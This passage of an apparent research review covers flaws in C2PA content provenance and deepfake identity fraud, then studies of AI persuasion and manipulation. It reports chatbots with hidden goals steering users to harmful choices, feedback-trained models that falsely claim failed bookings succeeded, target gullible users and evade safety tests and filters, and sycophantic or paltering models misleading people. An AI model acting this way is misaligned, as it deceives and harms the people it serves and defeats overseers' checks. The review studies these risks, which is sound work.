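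Golaszewski and colleagues found other faults in C2PA's cryptographic design. The signed data does not refer to the trusted timestamp, so someone can replace the timestamp without breaking the signature. The specification also lets a device leave parts of a file unprotected so that users can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the location unprotected in this way, and the researchers changed it without the validator detecting the change. Genuine files can also fail validation. An unaltered image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later. US federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

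An accurate record can also mislead. Young and colleagues describe what they call a reversal attack, in which someone discredits a genuine photograph by using an AI tool to make a trivial edit. The new record correctly lists the AI edit, but a crude display then labels the whole photograph as artificial. They suggest showing viewers the original and the area that changed.

The opposite problem arises when a valid record omits the use of AI but a watermark reveals it. Nemecek and colleagues submitted one of their misleadingly signed images to a public verification site, which described it as edited by a human. The site flagged their self-issued certificate but did not check for the watermark. They then wrote a program that compared the record with the watermark, and it classified all 3,500 test images correctly, even after compression, cropping and a simulated screenshot. However, they chose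 a particularly robust watermark and controlled both the signing and the detection, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the program would perform against a determined forger. It would find no contradiction if the forger had already removed the watermark.

In Microsoft's 2026 review, Young and colleagues assessed how much certainty 60 combinations of manifest, watermark and fingerprint results can give. Only 20 justify high confidence. In these, either the file carries a valid manifest whose hash matches the content, or a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches. A recompressed copy fails both tests unless someone has signed it again, even if its watermark survives. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results by default and leave weaker signals, such as fingerprint matches, to forensic investigators.

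High confidence also requires secure signing. Cloud services can provide this, but ordinary offline cameras can do so only if they keep their keys in protected hardware. Validators must also reject compromised certificates, which some of the tools that Golaszewski and colleagues tested failed to do. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has an interest in its success, but still expects in its review that sophisticated attackers could defeat all three methods. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. Their advice seems right wherever a false "valid" result would be harmful, because they produced misleading results with real products.

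### Identity checks under attack

The evidence on identity checks is much weaker. According to Bengio and colleagues, criminals have used imitated voices and faces to authorise bank transfers and to trick system administrators into handing over login details. But there is little systematic data on how often this happens, partly because embarrassed victims and institutions do not report it.

Chandra and colleagues quote a report from Sum and Substance, a company that sells identity verification, in which the number of deepfakes detected in fraud rose fourfold between 2023 and 2024. The increase could reflect more attempts, better detection or both, and the figure leaves out the fakes that nobody caught. Judging a liveness test used in remote account opening requires knowing what share of attempted deepfakes it let through, which can't be worked out from a count of detections.

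There is still reason to expect some checks to last longer than others. A liveness test has to tell a live face from a generated one, so like a detector it must keep up as forgeries improve, and Young and colleagues point to publicly available software that swaps faces during video calls. For automatic checks on voice calls, Barrington and colleagues note that most detection techniques analyse recordings after the event, and that monitoring every call as it happens would raise privacy concerns.

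Calling back on a known number works however good the fake is, unless the thief has also taken over the director's phone line. The check is more likely to fail because the clerk doesn't make the call, which requires her to hang up on someone who sounds like her boss and says he is in a hurry. A company can make this easier by requiring a call-back for every change of bank details, so she doesn't have to decide whether she is suspicious or risk seeming to accuse him. This argument is based only on how the check works, and a trial of how often staff follow the rule under pressure would be better evidence.

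### Which failures are fixable

Most of the faults in C2PA are engineering problems with known fixes. Golaszewski and colleagues propose tying timestamps securely to the content, requiring validators to check for revoked certificates, and protecting the whole file. Version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but they report that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns. Combining watermark and manifest checks would also be fairly easy, because software that reads each one already exists.

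Wider use of these checks would prevent most missing records and skipped call-backs. But as signed media becomes common, people may start to distrust anything unsigned, including genuine footage of human rights abuses from witnesses whose phones do not support signing.

Other failures would remain even if these checks were perfectly engineered and universally adopted. If a generator's output were statistically identical to genuine recordings, no detector could achieve an AUC above 0.5, however much data its developers used. The gains from retraining suggest that the fakes of 2024 still left traces, but future ones may not. Generative AI can also remove a broad class of invisible watermarks, according to a proof cited by Nemecek and colleagues. Even a perfectly secure camera would sign a photograph of a fake picture on a screen, because its signature certifies only what reached the sensor.

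Detection may also become less useful as a test for forgery even if it remains accurate. Young and colleagues expect most media to become a mixture of real and synthetic material. Once honest photographers routinely use AI to tidy up their pictures, traces of AI in a photograph will be weak evidence that anyone meant to deceive.

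## How does an AI system form a picture of a person and use it to influence them?

The companion app's remarks keep the widower at home because they fit him. The app, which imitates nobody, therefore needs information about its target, whereas a forger studies the person he wants to imitate. Several steps lead from the app's information to the remark about the widower's daughter, and researchers have tested some of them far more thoroughly than others.

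### What the system has to work with

A chatbot's language model composes each reply from the text it receives, usually the developer's instructions, which the user does not normally see, followed by the conversation so far. The developer can also insert a stored profile, which is information the system had about the user before the conversation began, such as questionnaire answers or notes saved from earlier chats. Adaptation within a conversation instead means changing the replies in response to what the user has just written. The companion app does both. It used the widower's saved remarks about the last two dinners and responded to his mention of the neighbour this evening.

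A stored profile can be crude. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked people ten questions about their personality and gave the scores to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They chose a short questionnaire because they assumed that a real system's picture of its user would also be imprecise. The manipulative versions of the chatbot had to reason about the user's beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions, consider the weaknesses that go with the user's personality, and choose a strategy before writing a reply.

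A system can also infer things about a person that nobody told it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), simulated users asked about politically charged topics, and the chatbot inferred their opinions from the questions. The wording of a question about immigration, for example, often reveals which answer would please the person asking.

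### Choosing an appeal

Sabour and colleagues tested whether such a system could steer decisions in a randomised trial with 233 people. Each participant dealt with either purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Every scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four, chatted with the AI for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

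One group talked to a neutral assistant. A second group's assistant had a hidden goal. Its instructions awarded it 100 points for steering the user to one harmful option, 50 for either of the other two harmful options, and none for the good one. The third group's assistant had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

| Share of decisions that moved to... | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
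|---|---|---|---|
| **a harmful purchase** | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| **the best purchase** | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| **a harmful way of coping** | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| **the best way of coping** | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful purchases (35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden goal), but the gap is large either way. The list of tactics made almost no difference to what people chose, so GPT-4o evidently didn't need to be taught how to manipulate people once it had a goal.

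The assistant with the list varied its tactics by topic, which doesn't require knowing anything about the user. It tried to make the user feel good in 45.8% of its replies about emotional problems and 29.8% of those about purchases, and it used urgency almost only for purchases.

The trial can't show what the personality scores contributed, because all three assistants had them, including the neutral one. That would have required a manipulative assistant without the scores. Participants were also playing a fictional user with a prepared question, so a profile of their own personality may have been less useful to the assistant than it would be in a real quarrel with a friend. Few participants suspected anything. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than one in ten of those who talked to a manipulative assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

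### Tactics used and minds changed

Akbulut and colleagues measured how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) separately from how much those tactics change people's beliefs or actions (efficacy). They did so because a model that uses such tactics often may not change more minds than one that uses them rarely.

Their nine studies at Google DeepMind involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. About a third of the participants read cards that argued mainly for one side. The rest had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro. The model always had a covert goal, and for half of these participants it also had explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. Afterwards the researchers asked people to act on their views, for instance by signing a petition, investing a small bonus or giving up part of their pay for a trial of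 a food supplement. The petitions, funds and supplements were invented, which participants learned at the end.

To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model search the public policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and "othering", which means setting the user against a group of people. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only the covert goal and told not to deceive anyone. The goal was therefore enough to produce some manipulation despite that instruction.

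The tactics don't seem to be what changed minds, since the version that used them over three times as often was not clearly more effective. In public policy, both versions beat the cards, with no significant difference between the two. In finance, the explicit instructions helped the model strengthen views that people already leaned towards, but had no significant effect on how many people switched sides or invested their bonus.

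In one health result, however, the model with only a covert goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preference for a supplement. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have been unusually convincing because they appeared as focus-group reviews, whereas the finance cards summarised analysts' opinions. They also suggest that safety training on medical topics made the model duller, and participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. The explicitly manipulative version still got more people to switch supplements than the cards did.

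Results for individual cues were also mixed. Participants were less likely to end up agreeing with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it used othering. These are correlations, and the causation may be reversed, since a model might appeal to guilt mainly when people are already resisting.

The efficacy measure also counts everyone who changed their mind, including people convinced by a sound argument, so a survey of changed minds would not show how many changed because of manipulation. A monitor that counts cues would detect attempts at manipulation but not how many succeeded.

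### Learning from users' reactions

In these experiments, someone wrote the hidden goal into the instructions, but training can produce similar behaviour without such instructions. Companies have an incentive to train chatbots on users' ratings, because the ratings are free and satisfied users come back. Williams and colleagues tested how such training might affect Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training.

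In one experiment, a chatbot talked to users simulated by language models, which gave some of its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training then made replies like the popular ones more likely and those like the unpopular ones less likely, and the cycle repeated. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot claimed that the booking had gone through, or asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Both replies avoided the bad rating that usually followed an admission of failure.

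The experiment most relevant to the widower used therapy-style conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, for instance to take drugs. The chatbot received a short description of each user, and the descriptions of this 2% made them seem gullible or dependent on it. After training, it encouraged harmful behaviour in this group and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The result held even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible. The chatbot had learned to associate clues in the text with the responses that similar users rated highly, so it personalised its behaviour without anyone designing it to.

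This targeting is hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with such users making up 2% of the total. The researchers also had another model filter out harmful conversations before they entered the training data. In the booking simulation, this stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

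The users were simulated, and the researchers chose in advance which ones would reward bad advice. The experiment therefore shows what training does if such people exist, but it doesn't estimate how many there are. Sycophancy in consumer chatbots may have a similar origin.

Later work used the reactions of real people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o tried to change the political opinions of people in the UK. They used these conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would shift someone's view. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would shift the person's view the most.

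This selection made open-source models 2.32 percentage points more persuasive and added about one checkable claim per conversation, but it lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The researchers were trying to increase persuasion, unlike a company that only wants good ratings, but they did not select for inaccuracy. Commercial models, which had already been trained extensively, became only 0.63 points more persuasive.

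### How much does a profile add?

All this might suggest that a system's power comes from its psychological model of the user, and two well-known studies support that idea. According to Akbulut and colleagues, *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale* (Matz et al., 2024) found that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 succeeded 64.4% of the time when it had personal information about its opponent, and that this raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2% compared with a human who had none. These figures are probably the same result expressed in two ways, since a 64.4% chance corresponds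 to odds of 1.81 to 1, which is 81% better than even.

The far larger 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest the opposite. Across three studies, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

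The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. They gave the model the person's initial rating and written reasons for it, trained models on conversations labelled with those details and nine facts about the person, such as age and political party, or used the same information to select the most promising replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point in any of the studies, while other changes had much larger effects.

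| Change | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| **Giving the model information about the person** | 0.43 |
| **Ten times as much computing power in training (estimate)** | 1.59 |
| **Telling the model to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive** | 2.29 |
| **Holding a conversation, rather than showing a 200-word message** | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| **Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, rather than one from August 2024** | 3.50 |

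Each additional checkable claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. By that measure, knowing about the person added roughly as much persuasion as one and a half extra claims. Some psychological strategies did worse than a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. They included moral reframing, which puts a case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

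The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the result that *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* quotes from Salvi and colleagues compares an AI that had personal information with a human who did not. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues report in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* that GPT-4 without this information did about as well as a human in the same study. This suggests that the information helped, but the 81.2% figure does not measure how much, because that requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the information.

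The profiles differed too. Those used by Hackenburg and colleagues contained opinions and demographic facts but no personality test results, so their small effect does not refute a finding about psychological profiles. Studies also differ in what they count as success. Noels and colleagues cite one in which people rated personality-matched political advertisements as more persuasive, but a person can rate an advertisement highly without changing their mind. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality altered how much people trusted it but had no consistent effect on whether they donated.

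A profile also has to be accurate, because a system that guesses at its user's character risks being less persuasive than one that doesn't tailor its messages. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested written appeals for donations. In both of its studies, appeals tailored to a different kind of person than the reader did worse than generic ones. Correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only one study.

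For political opinions and a single conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues' conclusion is better supported, because they compared similar conversations with and without the personal information and had enough participants to detect a difference of less than half a point. Much less is known beyond politics. Only one of the studies reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalisation.

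### More facts than a person can check

If a profile adds so little, something else must make these systems persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The researchers told the AI models to argue by supplying information, and did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

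The AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Forty-three of the debaters then had two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they used 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could have been due to chance.

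The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, whereas the AI without these limits wrote 294 words almost instantly. With the limits, its conversations had as many turns as before, so it had just as many chances to respond to what people said, but it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

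Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much opinions changed. Participants also found the slower AI less understanding, so the experiment does not prove that facts alone were responsible. But their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell nearly twice as much as their ratings of how understanding it was.

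Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why making more claims is more persuasive, and the reason affects whether this counts as exploited cognition. Each claim might add a little weight, as evidence should. Or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader, in which case a system that gives every argument has less need for a profile to choose among them. Or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong without weighing any of them, which would be the kind of mental shortcut that manipulators exploit.

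Some of the evidence fits the third explanation. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up when more of its claims were false. Rational persuasion requires reasons that a person can examine and reject, and few people could examine 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, even if all of them were true.

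The AI was also better at persuading people to give money. In the last experiment, the AI and 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for Save the Children each tried to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more.

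Most of the effect on opinions did not last. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

### One conversation and many

Nearly all this evidence concerns conversations between strangers. It covers adaptation better than long-term profiles, but even for adaptation it is indirect. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more. Adaptation may not explain the whole difference, because a conversation also holds people's attention for longer and lets a model make more claims. To isolate adaptation, researchers could show one person the replies that a model wrote for someone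 else, keeping the number of facts the same.

Researchers have directly tested stored profiles, but mostly with a few facts or scores collected shortly before a single exchange. None of the large experiments gave a model what a person had confided over months. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research, and Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people.

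That leaves the widower's situation largely untested. The companion app mentions two sad evenings and a missing phone call, and the remark depends on the app having kept those details and left out others. The remark isn't meant to change his opinion of a policy, and it doesn't overwhelm him with information, so we can't infer much about how well it works from a small average effect on political opinions. A better test would compare the same app with and without its memory over several months and record how often its users went out to dinner.

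## Can a person be manipulated with nothing but true statements?

The companion app's remark about the widower's last two dinners was true, but it still helped keep him at home. This is truthful manipulation, in which every statement made is true. It sometimes also deceives. If the widower had enjoyed several earlier dinners, a reminder of only the last two might convince him, wrongly, that such evenings always end badly. If every dinner had gone badly, the remark would not have deceived him, but the app would still have exploited his loneliness just as he was deciding whether to go out.

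### Ways to mislead with the truth

Suppose a company that sells an investment fund runs a chatbot to advise customers, and the chatbot never says anything false. The chatbot can still mislead a customer or make it harder for her to think clearly.

| Means | What the chatbot does | What happens to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| **Selection** | It describes the three years in which the fund beat the market | She does not hear about the other seven |
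| **Omission** | It leaves out the charge for withdrawing money early | She assumes there is none |
| **Misleading implication** | When she asks if her money is safe, it replies that a regulator supervises the company | She concludes that someone would cover her losses |
| **Framing** | It mentions the 90% of customers who made money, not the 10% who lost some | The same fact sounds more reassuring |
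| **Timing** | It brings up the fund just after she mentions a rent increase | She decides while she is anxious |
| **Appeal to a real fear** | It reminds her that her pension may not cover the cost of care | She worries about old age and forgets to ask about the fund |

An honest adviser also has to make such choices and may have good reason to mention the pension. The choices become manipulative when they weaken the customer's judgement instead of informing it.

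Psychologists call misleading implication "paltering", which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as actively using truthful statements to create a false impression. One of the paper's examples is President Bill Clinton's 1998 answer to a question about Monica Lewinsky, "There is not a sexual relationship." The answer was accurate because it was in the present tense and the relationship had ended months earlier. Paltering differs from lying by omission, in which someone stays silent while another person holds a mistaken belief.

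In one experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing and more than $60 million for commercial development, which the buyer planned. When the sellers asked about the buyer's plans, some buyers told the truth, some lied, and others replied that they had only developed residential property before, which was true in the story.

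| Buyer's answer | Sellers who then expected commercial development | Average lowest price sellers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| **The truth** | 92% | $53.6 million |
| **A misleading truth** | 8% | $46.5 million |
| **A lie** | 3% | $45.2 million |

The misleading truth worked about as well as the lie, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until the researchers revealed the buyers' plans. Their trust then fell by similar amounts whether the buyer had lied or misled them with true statements.

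People may also find paltering easier to justify. In another of the paper's experiments, participants imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year. When they could answer a question about past problems by saying that the car had started in freezing weather the week before, 71% chose to mislead the buyer. Only 55% did so when they had to lie to mislead, even though the lie gave them a better chance of a sale.

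One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, later faced accusations of fabricating data in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors is a website where her collaborators record who collected the data for their joint work. On it, three of her four co-authors on this paper say she did not collect the data for either experiment, and the fourth does not know. The three say she did help collect the data for the paper's survey of 184 executives, so the survey's finding that 52% paltered in some or most of their negotiations deserves more caution.

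### Does manipulation require a falsehood?

The main philosophical accounts of manipulation do not require false statements, since a manipulator can hide an aim or apply pressure while saying only true things. Even the view that manipulation is trickery allows for tricks that use only true statements. Akbulut and colleagues cite the philosopher Robert Noggle, who holds that manipulation induces a "faulty mental state" in its target. A false belief is one such state, but a fear out of proportion to the danger could be another, and a true statement can cause either.

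Telling only one side of the truth seems to be just advocacy in a courtroom, where everyone knows which side a lawyer represents and the other side also gets to speak. The students selling land had no such protection, even if they were free to look for the facts the buyer left out. The buyer who paltered and the buyer who lied intended them to form the same false belief, and nearly as many students formed it after paltering as after a lie, so it would be odd to call only the lie manipulative.

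### Five facts out of ten

A little arithmetic shows how far selection can move a person who reasons well. Suppose there are ten relevant facts about the fund, five suggesting that it is a good investment and five suggesting that it is a bad one. The customer starts with even odds. Each favourable fact doubles the odds that the fund is good, and each unfavourable one halves them. After hearing *f* favourable and *u* unfavourable facts, she should put the odds at

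2^(f − u) to 1

If she hears all ten, the facts cancel out and she stays at 50%. If the chatbot gives her only the five favourable ones and she treats them as a fair sample, her odds rise to 2⁵ = 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%.

She has calculated correctly from five true facts, but she wrongly assumes that nobody chose them for being favourable. If five of these ten facts were drawn at random, the chance that all five would be favourable is 1 in 252.

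### The listener who expects selection

Economists have a strong reply to this example. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a speaker who can withhold facts but cannot lie may gain nothing by withholding them. If the customer knows that the chatbot has ten facts and would mention every favourable one, she can infer that the five it left out are unfavourable, and her estimate returns to 50%.

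The same reasoning can force speakers to disclose. Suppose every used car has an inspection grade from 1 to 5, and sellers can show or hide the certificate. Sellers with a 5 will show it. Buyers then know that a hidden grade is at most 4, so sellers with a 4 do better by showing theirs, and so on down the grades. In the end, buyers treat a missing certificate as a 1.

This requires a lot of the listener. Little (2023), a survey of mathematical models of persuasion, covers only listeners who are fully rational and understand the speaker's strategy. Real listeners often fall short of this. The students selling land put as much trust in a buyer who avoided their question as in one who answered it.

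The listener also has to know what the speaker could have said. The car buyer knows that a certificate exists, but someone asking a chatbot about a fund seldom knows how many facts it could have mentioned. Suppose there are ten, and the customer knows that the chatbot picks out favourable facts but stops after five, so she can't tell whether the other five are favourable. Suppose also that each fact has a two-thirds chance of being favourable if the fund is good and a one-third chance if it is bad, so each one doubles or halves the odds that the fund is good. At least five of the ten facts will be favourable about 92% of the time for a good fund and 21% of the time for a bad one. Hearing five should therefore raise her odds from even to about 4.3 to 1, or 81%.

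That is much better than 97%, and over many funds her estimates would be right on average. But she would still be too confident about this fund, whose facts are evenly balanced.

Finally, the listener needs to know which conclusion the speaker favours. A car dealer's preference is obvious, but a chatbot's is less so if it has a hidden goal or selects facts to support whatever the user already seems to think.

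### A prosecutor who conceals nothing

A speaker can influence a listener even when the listener sees everything the speaker found. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the full result. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

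With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect one, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it would point to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent.

| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence | Total |
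|---|---|---|---|
| **Guilty** | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **Innocent** | 30 | 40 | 70 |

When the result points to guilt, the defendant is guilty exactly half the time. The model assumes that the judge convicts when the chances are equal, so she convicts 60% of defendants, twice as many as with a perfect investigation. (If she needed slightly more than an even chance, the prosecutor could make the test slightly more accurate and do almost as well.)

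The judge gets 70 of the 100 verdicts right, as many as she would have got right by acquitting everyone without any evidence. The investigation contains information, but the prosecutor designed it so that only he benefits. Expecting him to report results selectively does not help her, because he has not withheld any.

It isn't clear that this counts as manipulation. The judge has no false beliefs and reasons perfectly, so if manipulation requires damaged reasoning, the prosecutor has steered her without manipulating her. This conclusion depends on her knowing how the test works. Kamenica (2019), a review of the theory, explicitly assumes that decision makers understand how the information was generated. If the judge wrongly believed that only 1 in 20 innocent defendants would fail the test, she would put the chance of guilt at about 90% instead of 50%, even though the prosecutor had reported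 every result truthfully.

A chatbot that searches the web before answering also selects what to look for. It could search only for reasons why customers like a product and then report everything it found. Few users would know which searches it had not run.

### A chatbot that only reports facts

The prosecutor and the fund's chatbot both want a particular outcome. A sycophantic chatbot may have no preferred conclusion, since it only agrees with whatever the user said last. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a simulation to test whether such a chatbot could lead a rational user to a confident false belief. (This is a different team from the one that compiled Deepfake-Eval-2024.)

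The simulated user starts 50% sure of a claim that is true in the simulation, such as that vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user expresses an opinion, with a probability that matches her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time and says the opposite 30% of the time.
2. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
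3. The chatbot reports one of them. When it is being impartial, it picks at random. When it is being sycophantic, it picks the one that best supports what the user just said.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

In the facts-only version, the chatbot never invents evidence. Each item changes the user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so she would need at least 12 more items supporting the false claim than opposing it to become 99% sure of it. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became that sure within 100 rounds.

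An impartial chatbot almost never misled users. A chatbot that was sycophantic in just 10% of its replies misled them significantly more often, and the rate rose further as that share increased. A chance run of misleading evidence makes the user more likely to voice a false opinion, which leads the chatbot to pick more evidence for it. Restricting the chatbot to facts did help, since one that could invent evidence misled users more often.

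Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is from its replies. She resembles the listener Grossman and Milgrom had in mind. She was much safer, but the chatbot restricted to facts still misled her more often than an impartial one did when at least 20% of its replies were sycophantic. It even misled her more often than the chatbot that could invent evidence. The researchers suggest that selected facts leave fewer statistical traces than invented ones, so the flattery is harder for her to detect.

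The simulation shows that sycophancy can have this effect without lies or faulty reasoning, but not how often this happens to people. The researchers treat the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist, but her only source of information is the chatbot. A real person could ask a doctor, get bored or decide not to believe chatbots, and any of these might protect her better than perfect use of Bayes' rule.

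### What happens with real language models

Training can make models palter (mislead with true statements) more. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping assistants in 1,200 scenarios where the assistant had information about each product's features and the customer could see only the price. They compared small Llama models before and after training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. Top ratings became more common after training, but paltering increased by 57.8%. Unsupported claims increased slightly less, and vague wording and empty rhetoric increased much less.

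The researchers also estimated how much each of these habits reduced the value customers got from their purchases. Before training, paltering and unsupported claims did similar harm. Afterwards, the harm associated with paltering had nearly doubled, making it the most damaging of the four.

The same training also produced plain falsehoods. When a product lacked a feature the customer wanted, the share of replies claiming it had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. So the training taught the assistant to please customers with true or false statements, rather than to mislead them only with true ones. The increases in paltering were much smaller on two other sets of test questions, at 7.9% and 4.1%.

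In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers could solve the problem by requiring accuracy. Each participant was an American who chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued either for or against the theory. Participants rated how likely the theory was to be true, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The researchers told the model in one study that it could lie, and in another that it should always use accurate and truthful arguments.

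| | Allowed to lie | Told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Increase in belief when the model argued for the theory** | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
| **Decrease in belief when it argued against the theory** | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |
| **False claims when it argued for the theory** | 22.8% | 5.9% |

The instruction reduced the model's ability to promote conspiracy theories by nearly two-thirds and made little difference to its ability to debunk them. Part of the drop came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model did not promote the theory at all, often because it began presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory as instructed, its effect was 64% as large as when it was allowed to lie.

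That remaining 64% is evidence that largely accurate statements can mislead people. But some of the claims were still false, so it doesn't isolate the effect of true statements. The researchers therefore looked at the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Belief in the conspiracy theory still rose by 5.1 points in the study that required accuracy. The researchers did this analysis after the fact, and even these conversations may have contained some falsehoods. Costello and colleagues conclude that the model appears to palter, for instance by emphasising suggestive facts or leaving out context.

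The experiment and the simulation agree more than their titles suggest, since requiring accuracy greatly reduced the harm in both but did not end it. The requirement was probably at its most effective in the experiment, because an automated check rated 91% of the participants' theories false, and a false theory has relatively few good facts in its favour. Accuracy should be less of a constraint where the facts are mixed, as with the investment fund or the widower's dinners.

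The effect also depends on whether a model follows the instruction to mislead. In a later study by the same team, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, even though the researchers had allowed it to invent evidence. Three models from other companies mostly complied.

### True stories about vaccines

The best evidence on true but misleading content outside chatbots comes from Facebook during the COVID-19 vaccine rollout. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) combined experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourcing and machine learning to estimate how 13,206 links affected people's willingness to get vaccinated. They then accounted for how many people had seen each link.

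Unflagged links that cast doubt on vaccines lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, about 46 times the estimated 0.05-point drop from links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, a news report from an infectious disease research centre, describes the unflagged stories as often coming from mainstream outlets and attracting hundreds of millions of views. One was about a young, healthy person who died after being vaccinated.

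Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more likely than unflagged links to put the people who saw them off vaccination, but far fewer people saw them. Part of this difference in audience may be due to the fact-checking, since Facebook showed flagged links to fewer people. According to VaccineNation, the best predictor of a story's influence was how strongly it implied that vaccines were a risk to health, and a true story can imply this as strongly as a false one.

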